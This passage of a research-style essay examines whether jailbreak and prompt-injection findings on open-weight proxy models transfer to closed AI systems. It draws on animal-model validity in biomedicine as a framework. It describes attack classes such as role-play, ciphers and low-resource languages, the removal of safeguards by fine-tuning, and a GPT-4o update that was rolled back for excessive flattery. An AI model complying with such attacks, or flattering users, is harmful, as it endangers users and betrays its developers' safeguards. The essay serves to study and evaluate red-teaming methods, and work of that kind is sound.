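# When red-team findings on open-weight proxy models transfer to closed frontier systems

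## Open-weight proxies, closed targets and what counts as transfer

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws before a malicious attacker does. The term comes from security, where a red team is a group that an organization authorizes to imitate an adversary. AI researchers use it more loosely. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) applies the term to outsiders' tests of released AI systems, which cover a wider range of flaws than traditional security does and sometimes lack the developer's explicit consent. A red-teamer might try to make a language model write malware or disclose private data.

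Testers who want to learn about a commercial system such as ChatGPT or Claude often run their attacks on a different model, one that anyone can download. The downloadable model is the proxy (some papers call it the source), and the commercial system is the target. A finding transfers if it holds for the target as well as the proxy. Medical researchers make the same kind of inference when they test a drug on mice to learn about people, and they have spent decades working out when to trust it. AI testers face much the same question of what they must know about the proxy, the target and the finding before a result on the proxy justifies a conclusion about the target.

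### Open-weight models and closed systems

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run, inspect and modify. A closed system is a proprietary model that outsiders can use only through its developer's interface, with any filters and monitoring the developer has added.

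Open-weight and closed models differ most in what a developer can do after release. OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month, which the company cannot recall. Developers also cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies. Anyone who has the weights can switch off an external filter or remove the model's safeguards with further training, and thousands of variants with disabled safeguards are already in circulation.

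An attack on an open-weight model usually has to defeat only the model itself, while an attack on a closed system may also have to get past filters that the red-teamer cannot see.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. At that stage it has no particular tendency to decline harmful requests. Developers add that tendency by training the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, given by people or other models. Refusals, which are answers that decline a harmful request, score well, so the model becomes more likely to produce them.

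Models learn refusals of this kind in training. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, not in a separate list of forbidden topics, and it can fail on requests that look unlike the ones in training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training with little effort.

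A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, refused every harmful request that researchers at the safety organization FAR.AI made directly. But three jailbreaks that needed little expertise succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every subject area (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*).

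In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) will read, such as an email or a web page. The instructions are meant to make the agent act against the wishes of its user, who may have asked for nothing improper. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this agent hijacking and lists theft of the user's sensitive data as one possible result.

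Testers report results for both kinds of attack as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (a person, a program or another model) counts as successful. This rate depends heavily on the judge's threshold and the number of tries. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examines an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its main hijacking figures use the best of 31 public attacks for each model, chosen on a separate set of cases, so they are higher than a figure for the average attack would be. It also found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a judge that looks for any compliance could score the same attack quite differently from one that looks for useful content.

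### Why testers use proxies

The strongest technical reason to test on an open-weight proxy is access to the model's internals. A tester with the weights can read the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input, and look for what separates a refusal from compliance. The tester can also compute gradients, which measure how the output would shift if the input or the weights changed slightly. An automated search for attacks can use gradients to choose which changes to try next, while a tester limited to an interface has to try something, read the reply and try again. A failed request to a closed system can also be hard to interpret. Longpre and colleagues point out that an outsider often cannot tell whether a filter caught the input, the model declined, or the user interface cut off the answer.

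A downloaded copy of an open-weight model also doesn't change, so a second laboratory can rerun the same attack on exactly the same model years later. A provider can change or retire a closed model at any time, which may make findings about an earlier version impossible to check.

Open-weight proxies can also cost less to test. At advertised prices, AISI put one long hacking exercise at about $85 on Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. A red-teaming study may need thousands of attempts, so these price differences can determine which experiments researchers can afford to run.

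In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed weaknesses in their models. They knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Llama 2, Meta's downloadable model at the time, was popular with researchers partly because they could attack it on their own machines without losing an account. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic safety research after seeing a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, but *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes providers' terms that remain inconsistent and in places vague, and that can change without researchers noticing. HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of security flaws, offers template wording for a safe harbor, which is a promise not to penalize good-faith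 testing. The promise covers only the systems of the company that adopts it, so a tester comparing five providers needs one from each.

None of these reasons concerns whether the proxy resembles the target. Researchers would mostly rather test the systems that millions of people use, but those systems seldom give the access that rigorous work needs, so researchers choose open-weight models instead. A convenient proxy may still be a good one, but showing that it is requires separate evidence.

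### How close the models are

One kind of evidence is capability, where open-weight and closed models are fairly close. In 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific hacking skill, on which GLM-5.2 (June 2026) roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. On a 32-step network that would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests, and warns against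 applying either figure outside cybersecurity.

Other measures give somewhat different answers:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached that figure for GLM-5.3, a later model, on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI.
- On a general index of capability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on December 3 that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had reached a level that a public closed model had attained 93 days earlier. For the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, the figure was 177 days.
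- Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of roughly four to six months where the test questions are public and eight to ten where they are private.

The last comparison suggests that some open models look better on familiar tests than they are. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, a tester studying an unreleased system faces a wider gap than any of these numbers.

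Equal capability would not make a proxy's safety behavior a guide to the target's, because developers of equally capable models can make different choices about what to refuse, how hard to train for it and which filters to add. CAISI placed GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, but the model's safety behavior varied so much across tests that measuring only one kind would have misled a tester about the others. It refused most openly malicious requests, yet it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working software exploits step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison. It looked more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models and less resistant than the American closed ones.

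An earlier evaluation by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, found a much larger difference. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model then available complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models complied with 8 percent.

In the GLM-5.2 safety tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' external safeguards switched on and the open-weight models with none added. That matches how people would encounter them, but it leaves open how much of the difference in results comes from the models and how much from the safeguards. Published evaluations of the proxies may not help much either. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of the evaluation practices they propose, while most met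 none.

### Five kinds of finding

"The attack transfers" can mean several things, and one kind of finding can transfer when others do not. Consider two invented systems, an open-weight model called Larch and a closed assistant called Heron.

The narrowest finding is that one particular input works. For example, a tester writes a paragraph that gets Larch to draft a phishing email, then pastes it into Heron and gets the email again. In a real case, one of the three jailbreaks that Struppek and colleagues used was a text already published for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. Both models come from the same developer, which probably makes transfer easier than it would be between companies. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, since a provider can block one known text without fixing the weakness it exploits.

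A tester may instead find that a class of attack works, for example that role-play scenarios often get Larch to comply. If every scenario from the Larch experiments fails on Heron but new ones written for Heron succeed, the class has transferred even though no single input has. Even on one model, existing inputs can be much less effective than new attacks written for it. A tester who only replayed public attacks would have overestimated GLM-5.2's robustness in CAISI's tests. None of those attacks hijacked it, but it held out for fewer rounds than the American closed models once an automated system began tailoring attacks to each model.

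Claims about success rates and model rankings are different because they describe many attempts at once. Suppose Larch's developer and two rivals each offer an open model and a closed system. An attack succeeds on the three open models 60, 40 and 10 percent of the time, and on the matching closed systems 6, 4 and 1 percent of the time. The ranking carries over exactly, but the rates on the open models are ten times those on the closed systems. Success rates can also match when different attacks succeed. If the same 100 inputs are tried on Larch and Heron, and 30 succeed on each but none on both, both have an attack success rate of 30 percent. The transfer rate, which is the share of attacks successful on the proxy that also succeed on the target, is zero.

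A finding can also be an explanation of why the model fails, which is often the reason testers use open weights in the first place. Suppose a tester concludes from Larch's activations that it judges harm mainly from the opening words of a prompt, so a harmful request at the end of a long document gets through. Heron fails on long documents too, but only because its developer included few of them in safety training. Larch then has what biomedical researchers call face validity, because it behaves like Heron, but lacks construct validity, because the cause is different. (A third test, predictive validity, is how well a model forecasts results.) Since the causes differ, the tester's remedy for Larch might do nothing for Heron.

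The last kind, the absence of a weakness, is the easiest to get wrong. Larch cannot read a certain cipher, so it never complies with harmful requests written in it. The tester sees no compliance and wrongly reports that cipher attacks are no threat to Heron, which can read the cipher and complies. Capability gaps between real models can lead to the same mistake. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model, achieved the most serious type of software exploit on none of 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their external safeguards switched off, achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 failed because it lacked the skill, since its safeguards had not stopped it from trying.

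## How biomedicine judges whether an animal model is valid

An animal model is an animal that researchers study to learn about another species, usually humans. Some are healthy animals in a standard test. Others show part of a disease because researchers have bred, injured, stressed or genetically altered them. In both cases, researchers need reasons to think that what happens in the animal will also happen in patients. Because a rat cannot report that it feels depressed, psychiatrists and pharmacologists have argued about those reasons at particular length.

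Much of the argument starts from Willner's 1984 review, *The validity of animal models of depression*, which compared 18 models against 15 criteria, five each for predictive, face and construct validity. Researchers still commonly judge models of depression this way, according to a 2026 review, *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*. An older standard required a model to match the disorder in causes, biochemistry, symptoms and treatment. Willner objected that scientists still disagreed about the causes and biochemistry of depression, so a match on either could hardly settle whether a model was valid.

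### Willner's criteria

Predictive validity concerns whether predictions from the model come true. For depression, Willner asked whether a model identifies the treatments that help patients, including drugs of quite different chemical types. It should produce neither false negatives (errors of omission), where a drug that helps patients seems ineffective in the animal, nor false positives (errors of commission), where a drug that seems effective in the animal doesn't help patients. Drugs that work at lower doses in patients should also be more potent in the animal.

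The potency test turned out to be hard to apply to drugs with similar clinical doses. Clinical doses of antipsychotics span a thousandfold range, which gives a clear order for animal results to reproduce. But most of the common antidepressants work at 75 to 150 milligrams a day, so their doses offer little basis for testing whether an animal model ranks them correctly.

For face validity, Willner wanted the animal to resemble depressed patients in several ways. The shared features should be specific to depression and occur together in some real group of patients, and the animal should not show features that patients lack. Because antidepressants usually take weeks to help people, they should work in the animal only after repeated doses, or at least work better then.

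Construct validity concerns the reasoning behind the model. For models of depression, Willner asked whether researchers can unambiguously interpret both the animal's behavior and the human symptom, and whether the two are homologous, meaning that they are the same underlying phenomenon and don't just look alike. Both evidence and theory should also link the symptom to depression.

No model came close to meeting all of this. Willner scored the models on a nine-point summary scale, which he admitted was ad hoc, and the best two scored five. Six scored zero, including the oldest, which drug companies had used widely for screening.

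### A test that predicts without explaining

The forced swim test shows that an animal model can do much better on one of the three kinds of validity than on another. Researchers put a rat or mouse in a container of water that it cannot climb out of. The animal swims frantically at first and then floats almost motionless. When the researchers put it back in later, it goes still much sooner, unless they have treated it with an antidepressant.

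In 1984 the test looked fairly good at prediction. It responded to all the main types of antidepressant and to electroconvulsive shock. It was also the only one of the 18 models in which Willner found a significant correlation between potency in animals and potency in patients (0.58, where 1 means identical rankings). But in rats it missed the antidepressants clomipramine and trazodone. It did detect clomipramine in mice, and Willner thought this was probably because rats break the drug down differently from mice and people. The test also gave false positives, including for stimulants, antihistamines and opiates. Some of these drugs made the animals move more, and one group of researchers could tell them apart from antidepressants by running the test for longer.

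Face validity was slight. Floating resembles the passivity of some depressed patients, but Willner found few other similarities. The timing of the drug response also doesn't match. Patients typically need several weeks of treatment, but a single dose can change the animal's behavior, as *Investigation of Potential Therapeutic Effects of New Rapid-Acting Antidepressant Drugs* (2026) points out.

Willner concluded that the forced swim test had no construct validity. Its inventor, Porsolt, had named the animal's stillness "behavioral despair" because he assumed that it had given up hope of escape. *Coping with the Forced Swim Stressor* (2016) recounts an early dispute over that name. Critics who watched the rats closely thought that floating was a sensible way to save energy. The rats also defecated less on the second day, which suggested that they were less afraid, perhaps because someone had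 rescued them on the first. Porsolt conceded that the test was "not a model for depression in the rat" but maintained that it captured some aspects of depressed mood.

The forced swim test later did poorly even at finding drugs, which may be all a drug company cares about, whatever floating means. *Encore*, a 2022 review of behavioral tests for stress and depression, counted 109 compounds that large drug companies had put through the test. Researchers later studied 31 of them in people. Seven had antidepressant effects, and regulators approved none. These numbers show only the test's false positives. The other 78 compounds were never studied in people, so nobody knows how many useful drugs the companies passed over.

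### Objections to the criteria

Resemblance is the easiest kind of validity to see and probably the easiest to misread. Another model that Willner reviewed, learned helplessness, comes from experiments in which dogs received electric shocks they could not escape. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (Van den Berg, 2022) describes how the same dogs later put up with shocks they could easily have escaped. Helpless animals also move less, eat less and lose weight, so the likeness to depression seems strong. Willner thought this wealth of symptoms was a problem. Each symptom matched something in patients, but the combination did not match any group of them. The whole pattern came closest to a type of depression that does not respond to psychological treatment, yet experimenters could undo helplessness by making the animal discover that its own actions stopped the shocks.

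Sjoberg (2017), in *Logical fallacies in animal model research*, calls the underlying mistake a false analogy, in which a researcher assumes that two things share one property because they share another. For example, one strain of rat serves as a model of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). As the wait for a large reward grows, these rats, like people with ADHD, increasingly choose a small immediate reward instead. Research on patients suggests that they do this because they dislike delay. Some researchers have concluded that the rats are also unwilling to wait, but the experiment shows only what the rats chose. The rats might be responding to the size of the reward or to the gap between trials.

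Construct validity avoids this problem in principle, but researchers do not agree on what it is. Belzung and Lemoine (2011) collected six definitions in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*. Some require only that a model measure what it is intended to measure. Others require a theory of the animal's behavior, a theory of the human disorder and a way of aligning the two. Belzung and Lemoine found that in practice many researchers check only whether the causes match between the animal model and the human disorder. Two researchers who agree on the facts about a model can therefore disagree about whether it has construct validity, because they define the term differently.

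Predictive validity has a different weakness. Researchers learn whether a model has it only after testing in people, so until then they rely on the model's record with older drugs, which can make the reasoning circular. *Encore* describes how the forced swim test came to count as a model of depression-like behavior because it responded to some existing antidepressants, which were themselves only partly effective. Detecting known drugs is weak evidence for a test that was adjusted to detect them. Such a test may also miss drugs that work in a new way, a risk of relying too heavily on prediction that van der Staay, Arndt and Nordquist (2009) raise in *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders*. Psychedelics may be an example. Researchers are studying them as treatments for depression, but they have given inconsistent results in the swim test, according to *Preclinical models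 for evaluating psychedelics in the treatment of major depressive disorder* (2024).

Even the forced swim test's record with known drugs may be overstated. *Evidence-based severity assessment of the forced swim test in the rat* (2023) accepts that many studies support the test's predictive validity, but warns that studies with negative results are less likely to be published.

### Longer lists, and the question of purpose

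Belzung and Lemoine responded by splitting up the criteria. They treat an illness as a sequence in which an organism becomes vulnerable early in life, something triggers the illness in adulthood, a process inside the body produces symptoms, and treatment reverses them. They compare the animal with the human illness at each step, using nine criteria in all. A model can then do well on one criterion and badly on the next. For example, removing the part of a rat's brain that handles smell produces brain changes like those in depressed patients. But losing the sense of smell does not cause depression in people, so the model reproduces part of the mechanism but not the cause.

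Athéa and Heck (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* that a model can be valid only for a particular research question, because the question determines which similarities matter. Van der Staay and colleagues had made the related point that researchers validate an interpretation of the data rather than the animal itself.

Athéa and Heck's framework has five steps:

- State the research question, and be open about practical reasons for choosing the animal, such as cost or speed.
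- Check internal validity, meaning how reliable the measurements are and how safely the researchers have interpreted them.
- Identify the similarities between model and target. These may lie in structures, in what the structures do, in the processes observed, or in how each responds to the same intervention.
- Look for links between those similarities, ideally a shared mechanism that explains several at once.
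- Put the results together and compare the candidate models.

They apply this to two strains of mice with Huntington's disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys a part of the brain that controls movement. That region shrinks gradually in one strain, as it does in patients, and early and fast in the other. The fast strain is convenient for short experiments and might suit research on the juvenile form. The slow strain is better for studying how the adult disease develops, including changes that come before symptoms.

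The framework also limits how much confidence a similarity can justify. Researchers can measure the size of a brain region directly, but when they judge a mouse's anxiety by how long it stays on the exposed arms of a raised maze, they rely on an assumption about what mice feel. Athéa and Heck class any similarity that rests on such an assumption as controversial, however closely the results in mice and people agree.

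### The same questions about an open-weight proxy

These criteria carry over to AI fairly directly. Take the invented open-weight model Larch again, as a proxy for the closed assistant Heron, with attacks in place of drugs. To assess predictive validity, a tester tries 100 attacks on both. Forty succeed on Larch, and 15 of those also succeed on Heron. The other 25 are errors of commission. Of the 60 attacks that fail on Larch, five succeed on Heron, and these are errors of omission. The transfer rate, 15 out of 40, reflects only the errors of commission. A tester who tried only Larch's 40 successful attacks on Heron would miss the five errors of omission.

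Potency could mean how often an attack succeeds, how many tries it needs or how much useful detail it extracts. If one attack on Larch usually takes two tries and another takes 50, the first should also need fewer tries on Heron. The three jailbreaks that nearly always worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro present the same difficulty Willner had with antidepressant doses, because their success rates are too close to rank. A tester would need harder requests or a finer measure to rank them before comparing the order with another model's.

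Red-teaming can also produce false positives like those that stimulants produce in the swim test. Suppose an attack disrupts Larch so badly that it stops refusing and produces pages of nonsense. A judge that looks only for refusals will count this as a success, just as a researcher who measured only movement would have counted a stimulant as an antidepressant. Even if Larch were identical to Heron, the error would remain, because it lies in the measurement.

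Face validity requires comparing the whole failure, including its timing. If Larch complies with a role-play scenario at the first message and Heron only after 20, the resemblance is weaker than a yes-or-no measure of compliance suggests. Construct validity depends on why the models fail. AI testers are in much the position that Willner described in 1984, because researchers are still working out why jailbreaks succeed, even on models they can inspect.

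Belzung and Lemoine's longer list helps break that question down. In the examples below, a tester has found that Larch complies with harmful requests in Welsh that it refuses in English.

| Criterion | Question about an animal model | Question about Larch as a proxy for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Is this species close enough to humans for this disorder? | Is Larch the right kind of model? It would be a poor choice if it could hardly read Welsh and Heron read it well. |
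| Strain | Is this strain suitably prone to the disorder? | Is this the right version? A variant with its refusals removed would show nothing about language. |
| Early development | Do similar early experiences make both vulnerable? | Did similar training leave the gap? Perhaps both developers used mostly English examples of refusal. |
| Trigger | Do similar events set off the illness? | Do similar inputs set off the failure? Heron's users might mix Welsh and English, while the tester used only Welsh. |
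| Mechanism | Does the same internal process produce the symptoms? | Do both models understand the request but fail to recognize it as harmful? |
| Behavior | Do the symptoms correspond? | Do both give full instructions, or does Heron give only a vague summary? |
| Biomarkers | Do the same biological signs appear? | Does the same internal signal change? The tester can read Larch's activations but not Heron's. |
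| Induction | Does the cause have the same effect on symptoms? | As the tester translates more of a request into Welsh, does compliance rise in both? |
| Remission | Do the same treatments help? | Would adding Welsh refusals to the training data fix both? |

A tester without access to Heron's internals can still answer several of these questions from its replies. The question about induction is especially useful because an explanation usually implies more than the result that suggested it. If missing Welsh examples caused the failure, other languages that are rare in safety training should cause it too, and a tester can check whether they do on Heron. If they do, that supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a different cause could produce the same pattern.

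Athéa and Heck describe a method that suits this limited view, one that philosophers of science developed for extrapolating from one system to another. Researchers work out the causal pathway in the model, find the points where the target is most likely to differ, and check whether those differences matter. Their example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that can cause cancer. Mice and rats process it in broadly similar ways, but mice have an additional way of neutralizing it that humans lack. Results in rats, but not in mice, were therefore a reasonable guide to the danger for people. For Larch and Heron, the likely points of difference include refusal training and any filters on inputs or outputs. If Heron has a filter that recognizes harmful requests in any language, the finding would fail to transfer even if the two models were alike in every other respect.

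The requirement to state a purpose may be the most useful of all. Larch could be a good source of attacks to try on Heron but a poor guide to how often they will succeed, so testers can't judge whether it is a valid proxy until they say which use they have in mind. Under Athéa and Heck's first step, testers would also openly state their practical reasons for choosing Larch.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

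Shared ancestry gives biologists a general reason to expect results to carry over between species. Athéa and Heck accept that it makes generalization plausible in advance, but show that it guarantees little. For example, a single-celled relative of animals has a version of a protein that is important at animal synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The two versions share much of their structure, but the one in the single-celled organism sits in the cell nucleus and does an unrelated job. Distantly related species can also be more alike than their ancestry suggests. Switching off worm counterparts of genes linked to human obesity kept overfed worms from accumulating fat. Athéa and Heck conclude that researchers judge how widely a result applies better by comparing several organisms afterward than by relying on the family tree beforehand.

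Relationships between language models might play a similar role. Developers train on overlapping public text and borrow one another's published methods. Some also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Any of these could give two models the same weakness, so a shared history is a reason to test for transfer. The jailbreak that carried over from DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Pro is consistent with this.

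But models do not inherit traits the way a mouse inherits its parents' genes. A distilled model learns only from a selection of another model's answers, so it might learn to refuse the same topics through a different internal process. A developer could also leave the refusals out of that selection and pass on the skills without the safeguards. One model can learn from several others at once, and later training can weaken or remove what it learned. Training a copy of an open-weight model further is the closest thing to biological descent, because the copy starts with every weakness of the original. If Heron's developer had built it from Larch in this way, Larch would be an unusually promising proxy, but outsiders might never learn how Heron was built.

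The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) adds that an appeal to shared ancestry is harder to defend when an organism and its target have lived in different environments. Refusal training is a large difference of that kind, since two AI models with nearly the same early training can behave very differently after it. Measuring how similarly two models process the same inputs is therefore likely to give better evidence of whether a finding will transfer than comparing their training histories.

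Open-weight models have one advantage over laboratory animals. Mice do not normally develop Huntington's disease, so researchers have to induce something like it. Larch is a working language model with refusals of its own, and its failures are real and matter to its users. (Models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave are more like the mice.) However, Larch is only one model, so running it 1,000 times gives a precise estimate for Larch but no information about how models vary. Animal researchers face the same problem with inbred strains. *Selecting an Appropriate Animal Model of Depression* (2019) reports that one strain of mice gives negative results in the swim test. A tester who used only one proxy could likewise happen to choose a model that gives negative results.

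The largest difference is that AI testers can check their predictions quickly. A drug that works in mice may need years of further study before anyone knows whether it works in patients, and ethics limits what researchers can try on people. A tester can send an attack from Larch to Heron within minutes, if the provider's terms allow it. Errors of commission are therefore easy to catch. If only five of 100 attacks from Larch work on Heron, the tester can identify those five and discard the rest, so even a poor predictor can be a useful source of attacks. Errors of omission are still hard to catch, because the tester has to try attacks on Heron that gave no sign of working on Larch. Replaying an attack also can't show why it succeeded, and nobody outside the company can replay attacks on a system before its release.

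The target also changes by design. Human biology stays much the same between a mouse study and the clinical trial, but Heron's developer can change Heron overnight and has good reason to do so after a report of a successful attack. Bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic are perhaps the nearest medical parallel, though nobody plans their resistance. Each time the developer trains Heron against published attacks, Larch becomes a worse guide to Heron, even though Larch has not changed. A transfer rate therefore applies to one version of Heron on one date, and the tester has to measure it again after a major update, preferably with attacks that the developer has not yet seen.

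## How often results in animals hold in people

In biomedicine, translation means taking a result from animal studies to use in people. Estimates of how often it succeeds range from 0% to 100%, partly because diseases differ and researchers count different things as translation.

### How far treatments get

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) made the broadest count, in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*. They pooled 122 systematic reviews covering 54 diseases and 367 therapies, including surgery and diets as well as drugs. Those reviews drew on 4,443 animal studies and 1,516 studies in people.

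The main figures cover only the 281 therapies whose first animal study was at least ten years old, because newer ones may not have had time to reach patients. Half of the 281 reached a human study, and 40 percent reached a randomized controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Regulators approved 5 percent. For the therapies that reached each stage, the median time from the first animal study was five years to a human study, seven to a randomized trial and ten to approval.

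The animal results weren't necessarily wrong 95 percent of the time. Half of the therapies were never tested in people, so nobody knows whether those results would have held. For another 49 therapies, almost a third of those tested in people, the first animal study appeared after the first human one, so the animal results weren't predictions. Ineichen and colleagues also warn that their sample may make animal research look more reliable than it is, because people are more likely to write reviews about translation in fields where some treatment has already reached the clinic.

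### What the 86 percent figure measures

The same paper reports 86 percent concordance between positive results in animals and in people. This is compatible with the 5 percent approval rate because the two figures measure different things.

For the concordance figure, Ineichen and colleagues used 62 therapies with at least five animal studies each. Of the animal studies, 79 percent were positive, compared with 62 percent of the human studies and 50 percent of the randomized trials. They compared the two proportions for each therapy as a ratio, then combined the ratios into an average of 0.86. (The paper defines the ratio as animal over human. But animal studies were positive more often, so a figure below 1 suggests that the division went the other way.)

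Suppose eight out of ten animal studies of a drug are positive, and seven out of ten human studies are. The ratio of the human rate to the animal rate is 0.88. If another drug has two positive studies out of ten in both animals and people, its ratio is 1, although it mostly failed in both. Neither ratio is the chance that a positive animal result will be repeated in people. Equal attack success rates on Larch and Heron can mislead in the same way.

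The method makes agreement look high in other ways too. It leaves out treatments that researchers abandoned after animal tests, because a therapy without human studies has no ratio. Ineichen and colleagues also classed a human study as positive if its authors drew a positive conclusion, and many early human studies were small and had no control group. They suspect that weak design in both animal studies and early human studies explains most of the gap between high concordance and low approval. They thought it less likely that strict regulators are turning away many good treatments.

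Fields differ widely, and a field can do well on one measure and badly on the other:

| Field | Therapies with 10+ years of follow-up | Reached any human study | Reached a randomized trial | Approved | Concordance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory disease, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% | 0.88 |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Musculoskeletal disease | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% | 0.67 |
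| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% | 0.66 |
| All fields | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% | 0.86 |

Circulatory disease has a high concordance ratio and almost no approvals, while cancer has a low ratio and the most approvals. Some of this is probably noise, since the 20 percent approval rate for cancer represents three therapies and the cancer ratio is also based on three. But circulatory disease supplied more than half of all the therapies, so it greatly lowers the overall approval rate.

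### Why published rates disagree

Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019), in *Animal to human translation*, collected 121 publications that compared animal and human results numerically. They found success rates from 0 to 100 percent, with no clear pattern by species, study size or type of research (whether a drug works, whether it is safe, or how the body processes it).

Part of the spread comes from the choice of statistic. In one of the included studies, Alden and colleagues used drug labels to compare cancer risks in rodents and people for 287 drugs. The rodent tests flagged 73 percent of the drugs that were carcinogenic in people. Of the 161 drugs they flagged, only 20 percent were carcinogenic in people. Of the drugs they didn't flag, 90 percent were not carcinogenic in people. Overall, the rodent and human results agreed for 51 percent of the drugs. Someone could truthfully report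 any of these four percentages as the success rate of rodent cancer tests. The 20 percent is the positive predictive value, the probability that a finding in animals is also true of people. It depends partly on how common carcinogens were among the drugs tested.

The rates differ even when researchers count the same thing. In a study of five treatments for pancreatitis, 81 percent of animal experiments had a positive outcome, compared with 7.7 percent of human studies. In some dental research, animals and people responded about equally well. Leenaars and colleagues think the literature is too weak to establish a typical rate. Many of the publications were old, none described a protocol posted in advance, and 81 of the 121 had a high risk of funding bias because drug companies, regulators or animal-rights groups had paid for them or employed their authors.

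A newer review shows how much the answer depends on what counts as success. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, examined 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries such as burns and spinal damage, published between 1990 and 2010. Nearly all used rats or mice. Twenty percent of the studies concerned a treatment that went on to human trials for the same or a related condition. Among those treatments were 83 drugs with enough information to classify:

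- Three were clear successes, meaning new drugs that regulators approved for the condition tested in the animals.
- Four more had approval for that condition with some qualification, for example because an earlier drug of the same type had already shown the way.
- Twenty-nine had approval only for a different condition.
- Fifteen had definitely failed in human trials.
- The remaining 32 had no approval or only regional approval.

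Three of the 83 drugs clearly succeeded, a rate of 3.6 percent, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 10 percent. All 83 had already reached human trials, so the success rate for all drugs tried in rodents must be lower. Approval did not guarantee safety, since six of the seven drugs in the first two groups later raised serious safety concerns. Human growth hormone, one of the three clear successes, had helped burned animals, but in a trial of critically ill adults, 44 percent of those who received it died, compared with 18 percent of those who did not.

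Entwistle and colleagues also found that the four treatments whose animal studies most often led to human trials all failed or gave inconclusive results in those trials. One of them, the hormone progesterone, did no better than a placebo for brain injury in two large trials with about 2,000 patients in total.

A more favorable picture comes from the most famous animal research. *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena*, an article about the quality of animal studies, describes what happened to 76 treatments from highly cited papers. Human randomized trials confirmed 37 percent and contradicted 18 percent, and the other 45 percent never had such a trial. Of the treatments that researchers did test this way, then, about two thirds held up. Less celebrated findings probably do worse, as van der Worp, Howells and colleagues (2010) point out in *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?*

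### Why stroke treatments fail in patients

Stroke is the best-studied case of animal results failing to hold in people. In an ischemic stroke, a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain, and the tissue there starts to die. Researchers imitate this by blocking an artery in a rat or mouse, then measure how much tissue dies. By 2010, according to van der Worp and colleagues, about 500 treatments meant to protect brain cells had improved outcomes in animals, but only aspirin and very early use of the clot-dissolving drug alteplase had proved effective in patients. *Feasibility of a Multi-Laboratory Model of Middle Cerebral Artery Thromboembolic Stroke*, a 2026 paper on a newer rodent model, reports that no drug designed to protect the brain has yet succeeded in human trials and practice.

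The stroke drug NXY-059 came closest to working in people. In animals, it reduced the amount of brain tissue killed by a stroke by an average of 44 percent. The first large human trial was positive, but a second did not confirm the result, according to *Key design elements of successful acute ischemic stroke treatment trials*.

#### Unblinded and small studies

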